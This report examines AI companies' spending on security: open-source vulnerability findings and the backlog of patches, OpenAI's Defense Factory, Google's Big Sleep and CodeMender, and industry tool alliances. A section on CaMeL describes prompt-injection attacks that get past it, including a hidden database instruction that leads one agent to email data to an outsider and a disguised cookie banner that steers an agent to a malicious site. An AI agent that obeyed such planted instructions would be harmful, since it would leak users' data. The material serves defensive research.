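OpenAI has published the design of its "Defense Factory", a system in which AI agents find flaws, confirm them and prepare tested repairs for people to review. Anthropic has described a study with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, far faster than a human expert could have. Other defenders can learn from this work, but none of it comes from the utilities and local governments that receive credits.

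Hitachi plans to use what it learns in the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program to improve HMAX Cyber, its commercial security service, according to Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026). This may make Hitachi's customers safer, but other companies will learn little unless Hitachi also publishes its methods.

Recipients could contribute to research without revealing any flaw. A group of utilities, for example, could report how many findings they checked, how many were real, how long repairs took and how often a patch interrupted service. Researchers could then compare these figures with those from a group using ordinary scanning tools to estimate how much the restricted models added. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC would be a good place to collect such figures, since its participants will already have help confirming findings and organising repairs.

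## Support for open-source software and the shortage of repairs

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their fixes, so outsiders can check what happens after an AI model finds a flaw, whereas banks and utilities mostly repair their software in private. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched a few hundred of them. AI companies support these projects with cash and credits, but the credits mainly speed up the search for flaws, which was already the fastest part of the work.

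### Why AI companies pay for free software

AI companies build their products on software they did not write and do not pay for. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, hosts Linux, PyTorch (a toolkit for building and training AI models) and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to outside tools). A serious flaw in any of these could expose many AI companies at once. Engadget gives the example of XZ Utils, in which someone planted a backdoor that could have given attackers administrative control of millions of systems.

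A company that pays to secure PyTorch also protects competitors that pay nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, though a shared fund makes waiting harder to justify.

AI companies have also added to the maintainers' work, because their models make it easy to produce vulnerability reports. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, closed its bug bounty because of invalid reports. The maintainers had to read all of these reports, which had taken their senders almost no effort.

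Reports kept arriving after the rewards ended. cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 from Anthropic by early November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, gives the outcomes for 34 of them in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). cURL had yet to assess nine. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity, so fewer than a quarter of the reports it had assessed described a real vulnerability.

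Other maintainers have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Maintainers still have to read good reports, so their workload grows with the number they receive.

### The sums and their routes

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's programmes manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and places experts with important projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brings companies and developers together to work on security.

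The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS contributed $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total. The groups may therefore have paid equal shares, but the announcement does not give the other amounts. According to AWS, the money is for tools, automation and training that help projects keep up with AI-generated reports of flaws.

Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* calls the $12.5 million a pledge, and the Linux Foundation's announcement does not name any recipient projects. These sources show a commitment, but not how much money had reached maintainers. Alpha-Omega had previously awarded more than $20 million through over 70 grants in about four years. At that pace, roughly $5 million a year, the new money would last two and a half years.

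Anthropic also donated $4 million, split between Linux Foundation projects and the Apache Software Foundation, another nonprofit that hosts open-source software. In August, Anthropic said it had already made these donations. Some of the $4 million may be the same money as Anthropic's share of the March grants, because both went through the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic is separately giving the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, according to an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. Python is the main programming language of AI research. The money is for securing the index from which programmers download Python packages and for the foundation's general work. Together, the three commitments total at most $18 million, and less if they overlap.

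The largest single commitment to open-source security is Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the fund as consisting entirely of Claude credits. The credits go to organisations that help maintainers, to be used for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating the work in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. When it announced the fund in August, Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and had not yet named the recipients.

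Infobae reported that the same fund keeps OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, free for maintainers. If so, Anthropic is spending some of the $35 million on its own scans, which leaves less for other organisations.

GitHub offered a further $5.5 million in credits and funding, so not all of it was cash. OpenAI has its own open-source security project, Patch the Planet, with Trail of Bits, one of the firms that received OpenAI's grant credits in 2026.

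### One flaw, from discovery to installation

The value of a credit or a dollar depends on which part of the work it pays for, and one of Anthropic's early finds shows how many parts there are. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in how wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. The model also wrote an exploit that could forge certificates, which an attacker could have used to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

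A flaw like this goes through six steps under the procedure that Anthropic described in May 2026:

1. *Discovery.* The model reads the code, suspects a weakness and tries to prove it, often with an exploit.
2. *Checking.* Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report.
3. *Private disclosure.* The maintainers receive the report. By convention they have 90 days before the finder publishes the details, or about 45 days after a patch if they finish one early.
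4. *Patch.* The maintainers change the code, taking care not to break other software that relies on it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.
5. *Release.* The project publishes a new version, often with a security advisory. The wolfSSL flaw also received an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
6. *Installation.* The maker of a router or a payment terminal builds the new version into its own update, and the device's owner installs it.

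The maintainers had patched the wolfSSL flaw by May, but a device stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. The risk can rise for a while after a release, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. SRLabs, a security research company, also distinguishes between the number of vulnerabilities found and the reduction in risk. A finding reduces risk only once maintainers have accepted it, merged and released a fix, and users have adopted that fix.

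Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts its open-source findings at most of these steps. The right-hand column below lists the kind of support that could speed up each step.

| Step | Total by November 2, 2026 | What could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Credits |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376, of which 6,009 were real | Cash for specialists |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 went directly from Anthropic | Cash for people who check flaws and write reports |
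| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Cash for maintainers' time |
| Patched | 629 | Cash for engineers, and credits for drafting patches |
| Installed by users | Not counted | Faster updates by manufacturers and users, whom these funds mostly do not pay |

Credits can also help after the first step, because a model can draft a patch or write a test that shows whether the patch works. But a maintainer still has to understand the change before accepting it, since a bad patch to an encryption library could break secure connections for everyone who installs it.

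The dashboard's earlier figures show that maintainers were patching flaws more slowly than Anthropic was reporting them. By May 22, Anthropic's models had suggested 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to the copy of the dashboard's summary posted by Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, the models suggested about 91 more possible flaws a day, Anthropic reported about 21 a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws therefore grew by about 18 a day, even after Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals. Credits that pay only for more searching would add to this backlog.

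In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most of the reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much work. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first reason explains much less by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, that would leave 967 of those early reports with no known patch more than five months later. Some were probably duplicates, and others may describe harmless bugs that maintainers chose not to fix. The dashboard also counts any response from a maintainer as an acknowledgement, which could include a rejection. The queue therefore mixes dangerous flaws with reports that will never need a patch, and the maintainers have to sort them.

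### OSS Scanner moves the checking to maintainers

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers skip the outside review. Its OSS Scanner, launched on October 8, sends the model's reports directly to projects that request them. Maintainers apply through GitHub with a file describing the project and a test environment without internet access. Infobae reported that Anthropic had received 116 requests by the launch. An accepted project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports, then further scans for new flaws and any the first one missed.

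Maintainers can influence what they receive by telling the scanner which parts of the program to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. This should prevent some of the mistakes a model makes when it lacks information about a program's purpose. For example, if a program is meant to run any command its owner types, the owner's ability to type a harmful one is not a flaw.

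Of the scanner's 97 serious findings in the trial, 85 (88%) met Anthropic's standard for reporting to maintainers, far above the share that cURL accepted. The two figures are hard to compare because the testers saw only highly rated findings and cURL's maintainers know exactly what their program is supposed to withstand. People have also searched cURL's code for flaws for many years, so fewer easy ones may remain.

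The trial could not fully measure the burden of duplicate reports. Anthropic wrote in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, but its November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it stopped counting those along with some it had withdrawn. More than a thousand of the reports sent to maintainers may therefore have added nothing useful.

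OSS Scanner gives maintainers more time. An unreviewed finding has no 90-day deadline, though one can begin if Anthropic later confirms the flaw through its ordinary process. Projects can also pause the reports or leave the service. But Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with their verified serious reports and have time to investigate more, not for projects with one exhausted volunteer, which may need help most.

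### From 129,000 discoveries to 217 fixes

Anthropic reported in October that Project Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A month later, VulnCheck reported 217 fixes, but the two figures cover different software and different stages of the work.

| Figure | What it counts | Who counted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 129,000 | Flaws that Glasswing partners found, April to July | The partners, in a survey by Anthropic | Whether anyone fixed them |
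| 6,009 | Open-source findings confirmed as real by November 2 | Security firms working with Anthropic | Whether the flaw was new, and whether it needed fixing |
| 629 | Reported open-source flaws patched by November 2 | Anthropic | Repairs to partners' private software, and patches that Anthropic missed |
| 442 | CVE entries for flaws that Anthropic helped find | VulnCheck, from several public sources | Flaws without a CVE entry |
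| 217 | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | VulnCheck | Private repairs, and any patch not marked in the ledger |

The partners' total is the least certain. It comes from 33 survey reports that covered only some of the partners, who classified their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The average is about 3,900 flaws per report, but a few large software companies could account for most of the total. The survey may also have counted a flaw more than once if several partners found it in a shared component.

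CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the survey reached so few partners. That estimate would be too high if partners with more to report were more likely to answer. CNA also reported another 5,500 flaws that Anthropic found in its own scans of open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined findings, about a quarter, were rated high or critical.

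VulnCheck's figure of 217 comes from the public ledger of Anthropic's hashed findings, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, counted 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings, 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 that it had yet to report and 217 that had been fixed. Anyone can repeat this count, a considerable advantage over a private survey.

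But 217 is too low a count of repairs. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Partners that repaired their own private software had no reason to appear in the ledger. Even for open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reported, its dashboard listed 629 patches on the day the ledger listed 217.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had already noticed this mismatch, comparing 202 fixed entries in the ledger with 421 patches on the dashboard in September. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed its data carefully. The ledger may instead lag because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not the ledger's "fixed" label, so outsiders cannot tell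 which explanation is right.

The trend also depends on the choice of count. Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 between September and November. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208. The ledger's slower growth may reflect Anthropic's record-keeping more than the maintainers' work.

Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so most of the increase points to poor sorting by Anthropic. Garrity took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but he has better evidence of delay in 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

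His criticism of Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is stronger. This is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real, 6,009 out of 6,376. Those 6,009 include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code. The rate therefore helps show how often the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but it is a poor guide to how many reports will be worth a maintainer's time.

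Maintainers have also tended to rate findings as less severe than Claude does. Among the findings with ratings from both in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that projects apply their own rules, which Claude does not have access to when rating a finding. That is a fair explanation, but inflated ratings still do harm when a maintainer has time for only one repair that week and uses the ratings to choose it.

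Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE entries, and he treated this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. A successful defence would also produce a low number, since the aim was to repair the flaws before attackers could use them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody repaired early.

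After these corrections, a weaker form of his criticism still holds. By Anthropic's own figures, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them. Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. It had already conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and on its dashboard it describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

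### What it would take to repair more

Fixing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would cost about $3.6 million at the rate assumed for the utility's repairs (eight hours each, at $100 an hour). That is less than a third of the March grants. If each repair took 40 hours, the total would be about $17.8 million, roughly the maximum combined value of the three cash commitments.

This calculation assumes that the right engineers are available to hire. Only one or two people may understand a small library well, and they may have other jobs. An outsider can write a patch, but will need much longer than eight hours if they have to learn the code from scratch, and the maintainer still has to review the patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, made a similar point when the Linux Foundation announced its grants: "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He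 expected OpenSSF's practical help with sorting reports to matter more.

Companies repair their own code faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's paid scanning product, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to the fact that a company can assign its own staff to a repair, while an open-source flaw usually has to wait for a volunteer and go through coordinated disclosure. AI companies could close some of that gap by lending engineers to a project for months at a time, long enough to learn the code and earn the maintainers' trust.

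Redesigning software, the Defender Advantage Fund's third purpose, could reduce the number of repairs needed. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space reserved for it. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rewriting the most exposed part of a program in such a language could remove hundreds of flaws, including ones that nobody has found. Models can do much of the rewriting, so this is a good use for credits. However, the maintainers would have to review thousands of lines of new code and look after it for years.

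## Security research and tools produced inside the companies

AI companies' own employees do some of the most useful defensive research. The companies pay for it through salaries and computing time instead of grants to outsiders, so they have no pledge to announce. They may publish a paper or release a tool, but they rarely disclose what the work cost.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had run a team of AI agents on a common version of Linux for about 30 hours, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). The agents examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote 948 exploits that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The run used $1,213,430 in API credits at list price, or about $1,280 per exploit. That total is more than the $1 million fund with which OpenAI opened its grant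 program in 2023, and it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. The article's headline gives 948 as the number of flaws patched, but in the OpenAI text it quotes, 948 is the number of exploits.

The results of in-house work are also hard to count. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent ten months using an AI system to find vulnerabilities before describing it in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). The system had produced tens of thousands of findings, but only 12 had entries in the public CVE catalogue, and about a dozen more were expected. Google's threat researchers point out that cloud providers often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE entry, and that the catalogue has no standard label for flaws that AI discovered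 (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026).

### How CaMeL separates requests from data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, defends against prompt injection by changing the software around the model, so that an injected instruction can do little even if the model obeys it. The Berkeley group's StruQ and SecAlign instead train the model to ignore injected instructions.

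CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". In 2023 he proposed dividing the work between two models, one that plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but cannot act. CaMeL adds a way to track and restrict the data that passes between them.

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to send the latest contract to the address in Maria's last email. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

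1. The *privileged model* receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds Maria's email, extracts the address, finds the contract and sends it.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email.
3. The *quarantined model* reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot forward the payroll file even if the email tells it to.
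4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to the address and the contract. The labels record where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows only clients to read the contract and the address belongs to a stranger, the interpreter blocks the message.

The first three steps protect the *control flow*, meaning which actions the assistant takes and in what order. If the privileged model wrote a program with more than one branch, Maria's email can influence which one runs, but it cannot add a new branch. Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection in a similar way.

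The last two steps protect the *data flow*. Without them, a forged email could supply the wrong address, and even a sound program would then send the contract to a thief. The forged invoice is the same kind of attack. A policy that allows payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records would stop it, but somebody has to write that policy and keep the records correct.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

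Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work, such as sending email and checking a calendar, while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the original tests, with comparable performance on the tasks.

CaMeL did much worse on ordinary tasks in a later test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, compares the two on 629 tasks with attacks and 97 without. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59 (61%). The 30% figure is uncertain because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test and had an interest in their own system doing better.

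This design unavoidably prevents the assistant from doing some tasks. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever Maria's email requests, the steps are in text that the privileged model is not allowed to read. An unprotected assistant could do the job, but it would also follow an email from someone pretending to be Maria.

CaMeL's protection also depends on data keeping its labels as it moves through the system. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that plant false data instead of new instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 23.1% against CaMeL's normal mode and 0% against its strict mode. Attacks got past the normal mode partly because the software dropped some labels when the quarantined model extracted a value.

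Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. For example, if a program marks a message "urgent" because Maria's email mentions a merger, anyone who sees the word learns something about her email, even though the word itself doesn't come from it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL misses such influence because the branch that would have added the label never runs. Strict mode still relies on complete policies, which are much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes checking a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies as the program reaches each tool.

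Attacks can also succeed when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, with a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. They hid an instruction in the database to email information about some job applications to an outsider, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applications. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the hidden text as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the outsider.

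The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the security policies for these tests, so the results concern control flow and do not show how well the system would protect data.

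Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at each page before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens, including, for example, one with a cookie banner to close. The average plan had about 41 tool calls, compared with five for an AgentDojo task. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure may be too high, because the researchers' scoring can count a task as solved if any one of several attempts works.

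An attacker could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner, so that an agent carrying out a legitimate step of its plan ends up on a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm the first one's observations, but they designed attacks that could get around each check.

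The researchers behind these two extensions work at places including Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto, ETH Zurich and a start-up called AI Sequrity Company. DeepMind's publication gave them a design to attack and improve, a benefit that would not appear in figures for grants or credits. A company deciding whether to use CaMeL must weigh the tasks it leaves unfinished against the damage an attacker could do. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant that can approve payments than for one that only summarises the news.

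### Big Sleep finds flaws and CodeMender repairs them

Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, an AI tool for cyber defence, with Project Zero, Google's team of specialists in finding unknown flaws. Before language models, one of the main automated ways to find flaws was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing works well, but it often misses flaws closely related to ones that developers have already fixed.

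Big Sleep uses a language model to look for flaws similar to ones already fixed. A programmer who forgot to check the length of an input in one function may have made the same mistake in another, and the model can read the repaired code and search for similar mistakes elsewhere. Willison (2024) described its first success, finding a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached a released version.

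In 2025, according to Google Cloud, Google's threat researchers had signs that attackers were about to exploit an SQLite flaw that nobody else knew about, and Big Sleep helped identify the flaw before they could use it. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google would not explain how it had done this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the AI contributed compared with the people who spotted the attackers' preparations.

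Google also announced the first 20 vulnerabilities it had reported using Big Sleep, most of them in open-source software such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick (Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*). Anthropic later reported thousands using its own models.

CodeMender, which DeepMind introduced in October 2025, writes repairs for security flaws in code. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a program that crashed after writing past the end of a block of memory. CodeMender used a debugger and code search to trace the problem to a different part of the program, which lost track of nested elements while reading an XML file. Adding a check where the program crashed would have hidden the symptom without fixing the mistake.

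After writing a patch, CodeMender runs the program, fuzzes it and compares its behaviour before and after the change. A separate model checks whether the differences between the old and new code might break an existing function, and CodeMender revises the patch if the model finds a problem. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

In CodeMender's first six months, open-source projects adopted 72 of its fixes, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender also added annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library, that make the compiler insert checks on memory access. Attackers had used a memory flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most similar ones in the same code, permanently unexploitable.

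In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ program, CodeMender drafts a patch and tests it in an isolated environment. The patch has to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. Google does not send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

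This service addresses some of the maintainers' complaints about AI reports. A fuzzer's finding comes with an input that crashes the program, so the maintainer knows the flaw is real. Google's engineers also review each patch first, which saves the maintainer from reading the worst ones. But Kilian and Ingram describe this review as temporary, for the trial period only. If Google ends it before the patches are reliable enough, maintainers will have to screen them themselves.

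Faster repairs matter because attackers also read security notices. Google's researchers found that, in one case, another company's AI agent discovered a flaw and attackers exploited it within four days of its publication. An open-source project that takes two weeks to write and release a patch would be too slow if the flaw's details became public on the first day.

Google also sells CodeMender. A week before announcing the free service, it offered the agent to business customers as a managed product (Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026)). Before proposing a patch, the customers' version confirms that the flaw is real by writing an exploit and running it in a sandbox that the customer controls. A developer must approve every change (Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026)). The same DeepMind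 research supports open-source projects and earns revenue, so an outsider cannot say how much of its cost to count as a contribution to public security.

### Free tools and industry coalitions

Companies also give away security tools. The table lists three well-known tools from Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, then five projects that members brought to the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026.

| Tool | Company behind it or contributing it | What it does |
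|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | Screens an agent's inputs for attacks, checks whether its reasoning has strayed from the user's request, and scans the code it writes |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red-teaming by sending attacks to a model, scoring the answers and adjusting the next attempt |
| garak | NVIDIA | Tries a large collection of known attacks on a model and reports which ones work |
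| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights in a format that cannot run hidden code when somebody loads the file |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | HPE | Let programs and services prove their identity to one another |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Supplies digitally signed security patches for open-source software |
| MDASH | Microsoft | Coordinates AI agents that find and verify flaws in software |
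| NOOA | NVIDIA | Makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test, trace and audit |

A developer would use garak or PyRIT before releasing the email assistant, and LlamaFirewall while the assistant is running. Garak can find familiar weaknesses, but an assistant that passes its tests may still be vulnerable to an attack written specifically for it. LlamaFirewall relies partly on language models to recognise attacks, so an attacker may be able to fool it as well as the assistant.

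Releasing a tool for free does not oblige a company to keep it up to date. The Safetensors file format could go years without a new feature and still do its job, but an old set of jailbreaks would give developers false confidence. Before relying on garak, PyRIT or LlamaFirewall, developers should check when the tool's owner last added attacks or retrained its detectors.

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, to develop open-source protection for AI agents and other software. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports 27 founding members, while Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* reports more than 40 organisations. Members include Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. The launch coverage lists contributions of software, models and data but no sum of money. Several of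 the contributed projects existed before the alliance, so counting their development costs as new spending would be a mistake.

The alliance asked others to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and tests of AI models, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *Nvidia, tech leaders launch open alliance to strengthen AI security*. The alliance also asked regulators not to impose broad restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run.

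NVIDIA used July's attack on Hugging Face to argue that defenders should have a model they control. Hugging Face's defenders first turned to closed commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face then ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The example supports NVIDIA's argument well, but NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in it, because it sells chips that organisations need to run their own models.

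Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the alliance's founders, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* pointed out. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told the magazine that the main model developers needed to take part. Without them, the alliance can improve the tools around closed models but cannot change how those models respond to defenders.

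All three companies belong to an older group, the Coalition for Secure AI, which began in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open. Its working groups write guidance on subjects such as securing the components of an AI system and managing its risks. This guidance can be valuable to a company with no AI security specialists. Members contribute mainly their employees' time, which is even harder to price than free software because several companies' employees may spend months agreeing on one document.

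### Engineers reassigned in 2026

After their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved engineers from product work to security. OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to finding and fixing flaws during one security drive, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that more than 250 people from security, product and research teams took part, examining more than 100 areas of the company's services. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

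OpenAI then turned the drive into a continuous process that it calls the Defense Factory. Agents keep an inventory of the company's systems and search them for flaws. They try to reproduce each finding in a temporary copy of the affected service, then identify the team responsible for it. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, writes a patch, and an engineer reviews it. Further tests check whether the fix works once it is in use.

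The published results show that much work comes between a finding and a repair. Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of the findings in a running system. The rest were not necessarily false, since some tests failed because the copy of the service lacked a component or had the wrong settings. After this testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI had to reverse 0.53% of its fixes.

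The agents chose an acceptable team to handle the flaw in 90.6% of cases. OpenAI's engineers also found that some patches were in the code but had not reached every machine that needed them, so they expanded their checks on fixes already in use.

OpenAI did not publish the cost of the drive. At the $100 an hour assumed for a utility's engineer, 250 people working 40-hour weeks would cost $1 million a week. The real figure was probably higher, because OpenAI pays its engineers well and the estimate leaves out computing. It also leaves out the value of the products those engineers would otherwise have built, which may have been the largest cost.

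Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By the same method, 150 people working 2,000 hours each would cost $30 million over a year, nearly as much as the credits in its Defender Advantage Fund. But reliability work includes keeping a service running under heavy use, which has little to do with attackers. Without knowing how Anthropic divided the engineers or how long they will stay, nobody can say how much of that sum to count as security spending.

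### Separating research from routine protection

Much of this work is what any responsible software company would do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its network isolation, monitoring, patching and access controls, and used AI to sort almost all of its initial security alerts (Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026)). These measures are AI security, and they protect the public as well as OpenAI, since stolen models or escaped agents could harm other organisations. But they count as research only if they produce knowledge that people outside the company can use.

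By this test, CaMeL is clearly research, because other groups have reproduced it, found its weaknesses and adapted it to new kinds of agent. The Defense Factory is mostly routine protection, but OpenAI's published design and error rates are a small research contribution. Mandiant's tool is similar. The company used it privately for ten months, then published a description that other security teams can copy. Anthropic's reassignment of engineers is routine protection unless the engineers publish new methods.

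In-house tools often become products, which makes it harder to divide the spending by purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes how the company ran Aardvark, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities, on its own code for several months while outside partners tested it. Aardvark is now a product called Codex Security. The Defense Factory is also becoming a product, and some customers can already install a preview version (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026)). The single salary OpenAI pays an engineer to improve this software may cover protecting the company, preparing a product and doing publishable research.

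Companies also acquire security research by buying the firms that do it. In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tests AI models for weaknesses, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which secures AI systems. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* describes a service that combines CodeMender with products from Wiz and Mandiant, two security companies Google bought.

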